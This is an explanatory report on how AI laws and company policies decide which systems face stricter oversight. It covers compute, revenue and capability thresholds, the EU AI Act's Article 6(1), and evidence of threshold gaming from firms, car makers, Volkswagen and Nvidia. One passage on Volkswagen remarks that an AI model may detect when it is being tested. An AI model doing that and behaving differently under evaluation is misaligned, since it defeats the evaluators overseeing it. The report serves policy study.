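# What Puts an AI System Under Stricter Oversight, and How Those Triggers Are Gamed

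## What a regulatory trigger is and how it can fail

AI laws and AI companies' own safety policies place heavier duties on some systems than on others. Nobody can measure an AI system's danger directly, so lawmakers and companies rely on things they can count or look up, such as the amount of computation used to train a model or the revenue of the company that developed it.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, shows how much can depend on one such number. It sets a threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, used in training. Suppose two companies each train a language model and release it in the EU. One model took 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the other took 1.01 × 10^25, about 2 per cent more. Only the second is above the threshold.

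Both companies have to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The AI Act's *Article 55* gives the company above the line four further duties. It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce EU-wide risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on. Separately, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the line. The difference grows if both companies release their models under a free open-source licence. The company below the line may then have to provide only the copyright policy and the data summary, while the company above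 it gets no exemption, even though the two models might behave identically.

### Tiers, triggers and proxies

A *risk tier* is a legal or company category that carries its own set of duties. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) lists four tiers in the AI Act for AI systems in general: prohibited practices, high risk, limited risk and minimal risk. General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have a separate tier for "systemic risk", which the larger model in the example enters. Among company policies, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for dangerous capabilities has "High" and "Critical" levels with different safeguards.

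A *trigger* is the test that decides whether the stricter duties apply to a system, a model or a company. Most triggers contain a *threshold*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anything that exceeds a set value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. The quantity is usually a *proxy*, something observable that stands in for danger. In the example, the proxy is training compute, the total number of FLOP used in training, and the threshold is 10^25 FLOP.

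Some thresholds hardly need a proxy. Bommasani and colleagues mention the US limit on lead in children's products, 100 parts per million, which a laboratory can test and which is very close to the harm itself. AI triggers are more like another example they mention, the US rule that singles out banks with $250 billion or more in assets. Asset size is more loosely tied to harm, since a big bank is not necessarily fragile.

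Ideally, a regulator can learn a proxy's value before any harm occurs. The proxy should also be easy to measure, possible for someone outside the company to check, and hard to fake. Proxies differ most visibly in when they can be measured. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, a developer can estimate training compute while drawing up the budget, but cannot test a model's abilities until the model exists or count its users until people use it. A duty about handling training data is of little use if the developer learns only after release that it applies. To show why outside checking matters, they cite an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them. Few filings appeared, and outsiders could not tell whether companies that didn't file were exempt or breaking the rule.

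Training compute is fairly hard to fake. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, argues that developers of the most advanced models cannot easily cut training compute without weakening the model, though it concedes that a company might get creative in how it counts compute.

Danger meets none of these criteria well. It is hard to know in advance, because abilities can appear abruptly as models grow, developers can overlook them, and much of the harm depends on what people do with a model after release. It has no agreed unit, and according to *Bounding the Black Box*, no major regulatory framework has specified "acceptable risk" in measurable terms. Outsiders struggle to check it because most of the evidence is inside the companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that probably a few hundred people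 work full-time on outside safety evaluation. These evaluators mostly work on terms that the developer negotiates, and they need the developer's goodwill to see the next model, so the developer may be able to get a flattering result easily.

That is why regulators settle for proxies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends this as a stopgap, since compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until government agencies can evaluate risks well themselves. Brundage and colleagues add that a crude proxy is easier to administer and explain, and that companies can predict how they will be regulated.

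### False positives and false negatives

Any proxy puts some cases in the wrong tier. A *false positive* is a harmless model that is subject to the stricter duties, and a *false negative* is a dangerous model that is not subject to them.

Imagine 100 models, ten of them dangerous, and a regulator who can see only their training compute. Sixty took less than 10^24 FLOP, and one of those is dangerous (say, a small specialised model that designs toxins). Between 10^24 and 10^25 there are 20 models, two of them dangerous. Between 10^25 and 10^26 there are 15, with four dangerous, and above 10^26 there are five, with three dangerous. So compute does carry information about danger in this invented world, but the match is loose. The regulator can draw the line in three places:

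| Line (FLOP) | Dangerous, inside the strict tier | Harmless, inside (false positives) | Dangerous, outside (false negatives) | Harmless, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 9 | 31 | 1 | 59 |
| 10^25 | 7 | 13 | 3 | 77 |
| 10^26 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 88 |

Raising the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 exempts 11 more harmless models, but also four additional dangerous ones. Lowering it from 10^25 to 10^24 covers two additional dangerous models, but also 18 more harmless ones. The toxin-design model falls below the threshold in every row, and a regulator using compute alone might have to cover nearly every model to include it.

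*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the same three positions with the most advanced models of its day. A threshold of 10^24, below that frontier, was the most cautious option but could create needless burdens. Models at 10^25, level with the frontier, might already have dangerous capabilities. A threshold of 10^26, above it, would apply only to models whose new abilities were hard to predict.

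Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the regulator needs a second trigger or a proxy that tracks danger more closely, and better proxies are hard to find. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies pace themselves by shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), of Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns skills such as writing code and solving science problems, so two models with the same loss can have quite different capabilities.

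The harm from a false positive depends on the duties the tier imposes. If the 13 harmless models above 10^25 only have to appear in a government register, the companies behind them just have to fill in some forms. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* defends compute and cost thresholds on these grounds, arguing that registration and similar duties have little downside and give the government a much better view of the field. But for rules that restrict how a company may deploy a model, the paper calls for careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that regulators can adapt.

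The AI Act provides a way to correct each kind of error. A company whose model crosses 10^25 can argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, and if the European Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. This second correction is probably weaker, because a regulator with few staff cannot designate a model it has never heard of. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) observes that designation is likely to depend in practice on a small group of leading models that the authorities already know about.

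### Gaming, drift and coverage gaps

An error rate shows how often a trigger misplaces models, but not why. There are three causes to distinguish, because each needs a different remedy.

*Gaming* is changing the measured quantity, or the report of it, to avoid a tier while the danger stays the same. For example, a developer might train several models that each fall below a compute threshold and then combine their outputs. Stopping training early to stay under the threshold is not gaming if it produces a weaker model, because the danger also falls, which lawmakers may welcome.

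*Drift* occurs when changes in technology make a trigger track danger less well, without anyone trying to avoid the trigger. For example, more efficient training methods can bring a powerful model below a compute threshold. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the threshold in California and New York is 10^26 FLOP. Yet according to Kaplan's article, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than that to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, highlights this statement and calls it bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on checking compute.

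Drift can also add false positives. The EU's figure reflects the technology of 2023, and Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably cross it in the following months. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the figure when technology makes that necessary, but the Commission had not committed to a change by then.

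A *coverage gap* is a dangerous case that falls outside the trigger's wording. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) gives as one example image models that produce fake nude pictures of real people. These models do serious harm on a large scale but are nowhere near the frontier, whereas the AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The paper accepts that lawmakers may choose to regulate only some of the models that pose such risks, but it criticizes the Act for presenting this choice as if the other models could not pose them.

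All three failures can produce the same false negative. For example, a dangerous model might fall below the threshold with a reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. If the developer left part of the training out of the report, that is gaming, and an inspection of computing records could expose it. If better methods now achieve with 9 × 10^24 FLOP what used to take far more, that is drift, and the regulator should revise the threshold. If the danger is that the model makes fake nudes, a lower compute threshold would catch it only by accident, so the law needs another trigger. Motive is hard to establish from outside, so economists look for *bunching*, an excess of cases just below a threshold.

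### Goodhart's law

Writers on measurement often put all of this under Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that any statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for the purpose of control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the idea through a reformulation by Keith Hoskin to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it in 1997. Her version is the familiar one, that a measure stops working well once people turn it into a target.

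Goodhart's law describes only one of the three failures, gaming. Drift can occur without any pressure on the measure, and a coverage gap exists from the day the regulation passes.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant have divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which help separate gaming from other failures. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the *adversarial* kind as somebody gaming the chosen proxy. The *regressional* kind is imperfect correlation between the proxy and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone and so passes over some good short players, though nobody has cheated. The errors in the invented table are regressional. In the *extremal* kind, hard optimisation pushes cases outside the range where the proxy and the goal went together. In the *causal* kind, changing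 the proxy doesn't affect the goal because the proxy never caused it. A revenue threshold can fail in this last way, since a developer can move a model to a smaller subsidiary without changing the model.

### Five triggers compared

The five triggers below differ most in when their value becomes known, and knowing it early involves a trade-off. Training compute is known before the model exists, but it doesn't show who will use the model or for what. User numbers are a much closer guide to the scale of possible harm, but they arrive after the harm could have started. The product-law trigger can be settled at the design stage, although its duties under the AI Act do not apply until 2 August 2028, after a postponement described by the law firm Steptoe. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, uses both compute and revenue, and most of the law's duties apply only to companies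 that exceed both thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

| Trigger | What is measured | Who measures it | When it is known | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral safety procedure | Whether product law already requires an independent check before sale | The manufacturer, reading the law for its product | During product design | EU AI Act, Article 6(1) |
| Training compute | Total FLOP used in training | The developer | Estimated before training | EU AI Act, Article 51: 10^25 FLOP |
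| Developer revenue | Gross revenue in the previous calendar year | The company's accountants | After the year closes | California SB 53: $500 million |
| User numbers | Monthly active users in the EU | The platform or search engine | After release | EU Digital Services Act: 45 million |
| Capability evaluation | What a model can do in tests | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | After some or all of training, usually before release | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |

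## Measured threshold gaming among firms, car makers and chip makers

AI triggers are too new to have produced much statistical data. Labour law, company law and car standards have used thresholds for much longer, and economists have measured how companies respond to them. Export limits on AI chips are more recent, but Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, has already built several products to stay within them.

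### When avoidance pays

Staying under a threshold is worthwhile when it costs less than the duties that apply above it. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) models this tradeoff for US listed companies, which take on extra duties when their public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors, reaches certain values. In the mid-2000s, for example, a company with a float of $75 million or more had to file its reports sooner and pay an outside auditor to check its internal financial controls.

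A company can shrink its float by paying cash out to shareholders and borrowing to replace the money, but too much debt is costly. Suppose a company would choose a float of *z* if there were no rule. The threshold is *T*, and the duties above it cost *k* a year. In the model, getting down to the threshold costs

C = c × z × (1 − T/z)²

a year, where *c* depends on things like the interest rate on the company's debt. Avoidance pays if C is less than *k*. Because of the square, a company slightly above the threshold can get under it cheaply, while a company far above it cannot.

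Ewens and colleagues estimate that, at the $75 million threshold, a company with a natural float of about $95 million would pay the same to stay under the line as to accept the duties, about $122,000 a year. If *c* is the same for every company, the formula implies that a company with a natural float of $80 million would stay under the line, because that would cost it roughly $9,000 a year. A company with a natural float of $120 million would accept the duties, since getting under the line would cost it roughly $500,000 a year.

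Ewens and colleagues found an excess of companies just below each of three public float thresholds ($25 million, $75 million and $700 million) while the rules were in force, but not in the comparison years when they weren't. Companies just below a threshold had more debt than those just above it, but they had not cut investment. They were also more likely to release bad news in the second quarter of their financial year, but not in the third. The rules use the float at the end of the second quarter, and bad news reduces the float by lowering the share price, so the timing may have been deliberate, though a correlation can't prove that.

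*Regulatory costs of being public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024), the published version of the study, estimates that the three rules cost companies near the thresholds 1.2 to 1.8 per cent of their market value. This is the net cost to the company and excludes any gain to investors from better disclosure. Ewens told Columbia Business School that companies probably don't hold their float down indefinitely, because they want to grow.

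How far people go to avoid a duty can also be used to estimate what it costs them. In the US, advisers to private investment funds face extra rules once they manage $150 million. *The Cost of Private Fund Regulation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) uses the bunching of advisers below that line to estimate that compliance costs $54,000 a year. Most industry figures were far higher. A regulator who hears that a threshold will ruin small developers could test the claim this way, if enough developers were near the line.

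### How to measure bunching

Economists first used bunching to study how people respond to taxes, and it has since spread to regulation and other fields (review by Kleven, 2016, *Bunching*). The main difficulty is that researchers can't observe the distribution that would exist without the threshold, so they have to estimate it from cases further from the threshold.

Japanese fuel-economy rules make a good example. The government sets a less demanding target for heavier cars, and the target drops in steps. In the 2000s, cars just under 1,520 kg had a target of 13 kilometres per litre, while cars at 1,520 kg had a target of only 10.5. A manufacturer with a car slightly below that weight could therefore get an easier target by adding a few kilograms. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, used data on every new car model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, counting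 each version of a model separately. For the years up to 2008, they proceeded as follows:

1. They sorted the cars into bins 10 kg wide and counted the cars in each bin. The bin starting at 1,520 kg held about 389.
2. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins at the thresholds. This gave a first estimate of how many cars each bin would hold if the thresholds did not exist.
3. They corrected the curve. The extra cars at 1,520 kg must have come from somewhere, and the incentive was to add weight, so the lighter bins had lost cars and the curve was too low there. They raised it until the total number of cars matched the real total, and repeated the calculation until the results stopped changing. The final curve predicted about 104 cars in the 1,520 kg bin.
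4. They subtracted the prediction from the count. The excess was about 285 cars, and the bin held 3.75 times as many cars as the curve predicted.

If a rule is more lenient below a size threshold, such as a number of employees, the calculation is the same, but the excess appears just below the threshold.

The answer depends on the curve, but there is strong evidence that the thresholds caused the bunching. When Japan changed its weight thresholds in 2009, the spikes moved to the new ones. A spike could also come from a popular engine that happens to produce cars of a certain weight, but that kind of spike would not be expected to move when the regulations changed.

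Ito and Sallee estimate that manufacturers made about 10 per cent of car models heavier in response to the rules, by 110 kg on average. This is probably an underestimate, because the method assumes that no car moved up by more than one step. The manufacturers actually made the cars heavier rather than just misreporting their weight, which made the underlying problem worse, because heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to other people on the road. A rough calculation in the paper suggests about 103 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars.

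### French firms with 49 employees

Far more French firms declare 49 employees than 50. According to the AEA's *Why so many French firms are stuck at 49 employees* (2016), a firm that reaches 50 must set up and fund a works council, through which it consults staff, and report more statistics to the government. It also finds it harder to lay people off.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, take this spike as evidence that the duties keep productive firms small. They fitted an economic model to data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and compared the result with a simulation without the duties. In their model, the duties act like a 2.3 per cent tax on labour and cost France 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. The model also shows workers losing most and small firms gaining.

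That estimate relies on the firms really having 49 employees. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) checked this in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*. The spike at 49 appears in the headcount that employers write on their tax returns, but it disappeared when the researchers recalculated headcount from payroll records, which list every employee's start date, end date and hours.

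Some firms deliberately underreport their employees on tax returns to stay below the 50-employee threshold. About half of firms below the threshold declare fewer employees than their payroll shows, but this rises to about 70 per cent around the threshold. Firms with 50 employees are especially likely to leave out one person, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, so that they declare 49.

Firms can misreport their headcount because almost nobody checks the figure. It doesn't directly affect a firm's tax bill, and labour inspectors don't use it because labour law counts employees in a more complicated way. Yet the declared figure is often the only one that a trade union or an employee can look up, so in practice it acts as the trigger for a works council. The share of firms with a works council jumps from about 25 to 60 per cent when the declared headcount passes 49, but practically doesn't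 jump when the real headcount reaches 50.

Askenazy and colleagues also found that firms that under-reported grew about as fast afterwards as those that didn't. If most of the spike is false paperwork, the rules probably hold back growth much less than the estimate of 3.4 per cent of GDP implies. But many workers lack the works council the law entitles them to.

### Volkswagen and the emissions test

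Volkswagen gamed the emissions test rather than the threshold. US law limits how much nitrogen oxide a car may emit, and officials check this with a standard laboratory procedure. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected the test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during it. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

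Volkswagen's software could detect an emissions test because the procedure was public and always the same. It used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, which cites the EPA's violation notice.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test three European diesels, two of them Volkswagens, on the road. The results did not match those from the laboratory. The EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) then investigated and demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what it had done, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

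A bunching study of the official results could not have uncovered this, because those results contained no road measurements. The same weakness matters for capability evaluations, because an AI model may also be able to detect when it is being tested.

### Chips built to fit export limits

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it reached both of two limits, one on computing performance and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which was essentially an A100 with its data link slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia later made the H800, a version of the newer H100 with a similar cut. Slowing the data link was enough to bring a chip below one of the limits, so Nvidia could leave computing performance almost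 untouched.

The slower link made these chips somewhat worse for training large models, because that takes thousands of chips working together. The government wanted that part of the change, so only the rest counts as gaming.

In October 2023 the government dropped the limit on the data link and judged chips by their total computing performance and how densely it was packed, so both the A800 and the H800 now needed a licence. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had far less computing performance but kept very fast memory, a great advantage for running a trained model. The government halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed that decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

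By 2026 the argument was mostly about who could have which chips, and where. The US began licensing sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. In July a US official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, 2026, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). China has its own import controls. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries in August. Each Chinese buyer's US licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

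Chinese companies could also get chips through subsidiaries abroad. On 31 May 2026 the US Commerce Department confirmed that a sale of advanced chips needs a licence whenever the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, even if the buyer is elsewhere. An enforcement gap may have let such sales through without a licence for 18 months, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), though officials disputed whether the gap had existed.

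A Chinese company that could not legally buy a chip could still rent time on one in a foreign data centre, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. This was a coverage gap, since the rules dealt with selling and shipping chips. The US tightened its controls on access through overseas data centres in November 2026, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026).

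### What made avoidance easier

All these rules use a precise number, which is easiest to exploit for someone who can hit it exactly. Japanese manufacturers can control a car's weight to within 10 kg, so their cars cluster right at the threshold. A listed company can't control its share price, so its float may drift over the threshold by accident. Some companies leave a margin, so the unusually large number of companies below the threshold is more spread out. Nvidia has even more control than the car makers, because it decides a chip's specifications before making it.

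Who does the measuring also matters. French employers could change their reported headcount without changing their actual size, because they supplied the figure themselves and nobody compared it with the payroll. Askenazy and colleagues suggest that the authorities use payroll data instead, which employers can't easily falsify and which carry heavy fines for errors. Car weight and share prices are harder to misreport, so car makers had to make their cars heavier and listed companies had to take on debt. Volkswagen showed that independent measurement isn't enough if it is predictable.

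Revising a rule quickly shortens the time each workaround is useful. The A800 was on the market for less than a year before the US redefined its limits, whereas French employers could use the same workaround at the same threshold for many years. But revision does not remove the incentive to game the rule. When Japan moved its weight steps, car makers adjusted their cars' weights to match, and when the US redefined its chip limits, Nvidia designed the H20. Measuring something closer to the harm is a more lasting fix. Japan could set one fuel-economy target for all cars and let manufacturers trade credits. Ito and Sallee argue that this would spread the costs of compliance without giving anyone a reason to add weight.

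### Why AI models are a harder case

The statistical method needs many cases, and few AI developers are near any threshold. Ito and Sallee had between 1,100 and 1,700 versions of cars for each year, whereas Bertuzzi estimated in April 2026 that tens of models would soon cross the EU's compute threshold. If a smooth curve predicts four models just below a threshold and seven turn up, that is 75 per cent too many, but chance alone would produce seven or more about one time in nine. With 104 cars predicted, chance would almost never produce a 75 per cent excess.

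The curve would be hard to draw for AI. French firm sizes change slowly, so one year's sizes predict the next year's well, but the amount of compute used for a leading model can grow several times over in a year or two. The method also doesn't work for brand-new rules, according to Columbia Business School. And AI has no equivalent of the French payroll records, because many developers don't publish how much compute they used.

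Even a clear result would not show which cases involved gaming. Of the 389 Japanese cars at 1,520 kg, about 104 would have weighed that much anyway, and the method cannot be used to identify them. This matters little in a study of average car weight, but a regulator worried about one dangerous AI model needs to know which model it is.

For AI models, the chip and Volkswagen cases are probably better guides than the French and Japanese ones, because the gaming could be detected without a large sample. Comparing the A800's specifications with the A100's and with the rule was enough to show what the chip was for, and outsiders caught Volkswagen after testing three cars. There are so few AI developers that a regulator could examine each one's computing records and test its models directly, provided the law gives it access.

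## Sectoral safety procedures as the trigger in the EU AI Act

The first of the five triggers, Article 6(1) of the AI Act, applies when older EU law already requires an outside body to check a product before sale. AI that matters to that product's safety then falls into the Act's high-risk tier. Because the trigger has no numerical threshold, products cannot bunch below one.

The company that develops a high-risk system (the "provider" in the Act) must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and keep the system accurate and secure. It also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and changing the product. After sale, it must monitor how the AI performs and report serious incidents. The Act's compute threshold for general-purpose models is a separate trigger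 with its own duties.

### The two conditions of Article 6(1)

The European Commission's *Article 6*, a page of its online guide to the Act, gives the rule as lawmakers passed it in 2024. An AI system in a product is high-risk if it meets both of these conditions:

1. The AI system is itself a product under one of the laws in the Act's Annex I, or its provider intends it as a *safety component* of such a product.
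2. The product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment before it goes on sale. This is a check by an independent body that the product meets the legal requirements.

Annex I lists laws, not individual products. Section A includes the laws on toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment and medical devices. Section B includes those on cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery. For a Section B product, Article 6(1) still decides whether the AI is high-risk, but the provider's duties come later, through changes to the product law. An AI product that no Annex I law covers can't become high-risk under Article 6(1), however dangerous it is. It could still qualify under Article 6(2), which covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and border control.

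The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be a safety component. The first is that the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A camera system that stops an industrial robot when somebody walks up to it clearly qualifies. The second is that the system has a different purpose, but its failure would endanger people or property. The draft's example is AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently, which is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. AI that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not one, because the worst result is a cold room or a higher bill.

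A provider has much more control over the intended-purpose test than over the failure test, because it writes the intended purpose itself, in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. The consequences of a failure depend on the product's design.

### Notified bodies and the assessment modules

A *notified body* is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has appointed to check products under a particular EU law. It must be competent and independent, but many legal scholars have criticised the fact that the manufacturer is its client.

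A 2008 EU decision set out eight standard procedures, modules A to H, for lawmakers to choose from when they write product laws. Some modules have numbered variants. Medical devices follow their own procedures, which also range from self-assessment to full outside review.

| Module | What happens | Does an outside body take part? |
|---|---|---|
| A | The manufacturer checks its own design and production | No |
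| A1, A2 | As A, with supervised product tests (A1) or random checks (A2) | Either an outside body or the manufacturer's own accredited in-house body |
| B | A notified body examines the design; a production module must follow | Yes |
| C | The manufacturer checks that production matches the approved design | No, but C always follows B |
| C1, C2 | As C, with supervised tests (C1) or random checks (C2) | As A1 and A2, and always after B |
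| D, E | A notified body approves the quality system for production (D) or for final inspection (E) | Yes |
| F | A notified body verifies the finished products | Yes |
| G | A notified body checks a single unit | Yes |
| H | A notified body approves the quality system for design and production; H1 adds an examination of the design | Yes |

Lawmakers reserve Module A for simple products that pose a low risk to the public. Module A involves no third party, so a product that needs only Module A does not meet the second condition of Article 6(1), which requires third-party assessment. Its AI stays outside the high-risk tier even if it is a safety component. The Act in effect relies on the people who wrote the product law having judged the danger correctly.

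In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues (2026) mapped which modules each law in Section A allows for each kind of product. They found that each of the eight modules is allowed for at least one kind. The four researchers work for the German Accreditation Body, which checks the competence of organisations that assess conformity, but they write in their own name.

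It is unclear whether products that can use modules A1 or A2 fall inside the tier. Jacobs and colleagues place them outside it, because a manufacturer can use an in-house body. But they also note that the law on recreational boats doesn't allow in-house bodies for A1. A boat that follows A1 therefore seems to need an outside check, which would put its AI inside the tier.

### A lift door and a thermostat

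An AI system might decide when a lift's doors close and whether something is in the way. Lifts are covered by a law listed in Section A of Annex I. The provider might describe the system's purpose as moving people efficiently, which would fail the purpose test. But if the system fails, the doors can close on a passenger and injure them, so it passes the failure test and is a safety component. Every procedure that the lift law allows for a complete lift involves a notified body, so the second condition is also met and the system is high-risk.

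The law on radio equipment, which is also in Section A, covers a wireless thermostat that learns a household's routines. If the thermostat's AI fails, the occupants are uncomfortable or pay more for heating, so the AI is not a safety component and the rest of the test does not apply.

Suppose instead that the thermostat controls the heating for frail residents, and a fault in midwinter could endanger them. The AI is then a safety component, but the radio equipment law lets a manufacturer use Module A to show that a product is safe. That law can require a notified body for other reasons, such as interference with radio signals, but since July 2026 checks unrelated to health and safety have not counted under the AI Act. So the thermostat probably remains outside the tier.

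### What the product classes miss

The thermostat illustrates Jacobs and colleagues' main criticism. Most of the laws in Section A classify products by older kinds of danger. A medical device's class depends on factors such as how invasive it is and whether its materials could be toxic, and the procedure for a boat depends partly on its size. Lawmakers mostly chose these classes without considering that AI might run a safety function. Adding AI to a product in a low-risk class can therefore make it more dangerous without changing its class.

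AI can also bring new kinds of danger. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical forklift with AI-controlled emergency braking. The system doesn't recognise a worker who steps out from behind some boxes, so the truck doesn't brake. Nobody can tell whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, because the system kept no record. An inspection designed for brake discs and hydraulics could easily miss both problems.

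According to the AI Act's preamble, machinery and medical devices that contain AI may present risks that the product laws don't address. This weakness was already known when the Act passed, so it is better described as a coverage gap than as drift.

The 2023 Machinery Regulation partly closes the gap for the products it covers. It requires a third-party assessment wherever machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" ensures a safety function, so such a system automatically meets the second condition of Article 6(1). Jacobs and colleagues call this a workaround, since the machinery law does what the AI Act's own classification rule should have done. Medical device law has similar arrangements, but most of the other laws do not.

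The workaround also covers only systems whose behaviour evolves. A manufacturer could train a braking system, freeze it before sale and argue that it no longer evolves. Freezing stops the system from getting worse by learning from bad data in use, but the frozen system can still fail to recognise a person. If the machine is of a type that otherwise needs only Module A, nobody outside the company would have to check the system.

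Custom-made medical devices are the clearest false negative in the mapping. A device made for one particular patient doesn't need assessment by a notified body, even in a high-risk class, unless it is a Class III implant. Class III, the highest class, includes software used to inform treatment decisions that could kill a patient or do irreversible harm. If such software is custom-made, its AI falls outside the high-risk tier, so the provider avoids the outside check and all the other duties of that tier. The AI Act has no fallback for products that a sectoral law classifies as dangerous but exempts from third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues think lawmakers probably didn't intend this, and they want it fixed urgently.

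The exemption would be hard to use for a mass-market product, because the Medical Devices Regulation restricts it to devices made to a written prescription for a particular patient. But AI is well suited to personalised medicine, so the number of exempt devices could grow even if no one tries to exploit the exemption.

The mapping, an analysis of legal texts, shows where dangerous AI can fall outside the tier but not how many products do.

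### The dispute over harmonised standards

A *harmonised standard* is a European technical standard, and a product that follows it is presumed to meet the law's requirements. Under several product laws, including those for toys, some types of machinery and some boats, manufacturers can assess a product themselves under Module A if they follow the harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, they need a notified body.

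Suppose a toy robot uses AI to stop moving when it gets too close to a child's face. The manufacturer follows the toy standards in full and so doesn't need a notified body. Is the AI high-risk?

On a literal reading of Article 6(1), this toy isn't high-risk, because it doesn't meet the second condition, that the law require a third-party assessment. The manufacturer would have left the high-risk tier by following a toy standard that might not mention AI. Any company with access to a suitable standard could legally do the same.

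Jacobs and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from a different part of the Act. Article 43(3) sets out how providers of high-risk AI in products must prove that they comply. It lets a manufacturer use the self-assessment option in a product law only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards that cover the AI Act's requirements. Article 43 applies only to high-risk systems, so if choosing self-assessment took a product out of the high-risk tier, this rule could never apply. The rule has an effect only if products are classified as if the manufacturer had not used any standards. On this reading, the toy robot is high-risk, and so are many other products that the literal reading would exclude.

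The European Commission takes the same position in its draft guidelines. It says that a manufacturer may choose how to prove compliance but cannot use that choice to decide its own risk tier. Its reasoning is slightly different. It looks at whether the product faces extra scrutiny before sale, and it counts compulsory use of harmonised standards as extra scrutiny. The Commission also cites the preamble to the 2025 Toy Safety Regulation, which says that a toy manufacturer's choice of procedure should not affect the classification of its AI.

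The argument from Article 43(3) seems stronger than the Commission's, because Article 6(1) mentions only third-party assessment and the Commission has to read "equivalent mechanisms" into it. Even the final guidelines would not bind a court.

### What the July 2026 amendment changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. Under the amended Article 43(3), according to the official text on EUR-Lex, classifying a product as high-risk doesn't affect the manufacturer's choice of procedure, so a manufacturer doesn't have to go to a notified body just because its product contains high-risk AI.

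This makes the literal reading very hard to defend, because the new sentences make sense only if a product can be high-risk and still qualify for self-assessment. Parliament and Council did not reword the second condition of Article 6(1), so a company could still argue for the literal reading in court.

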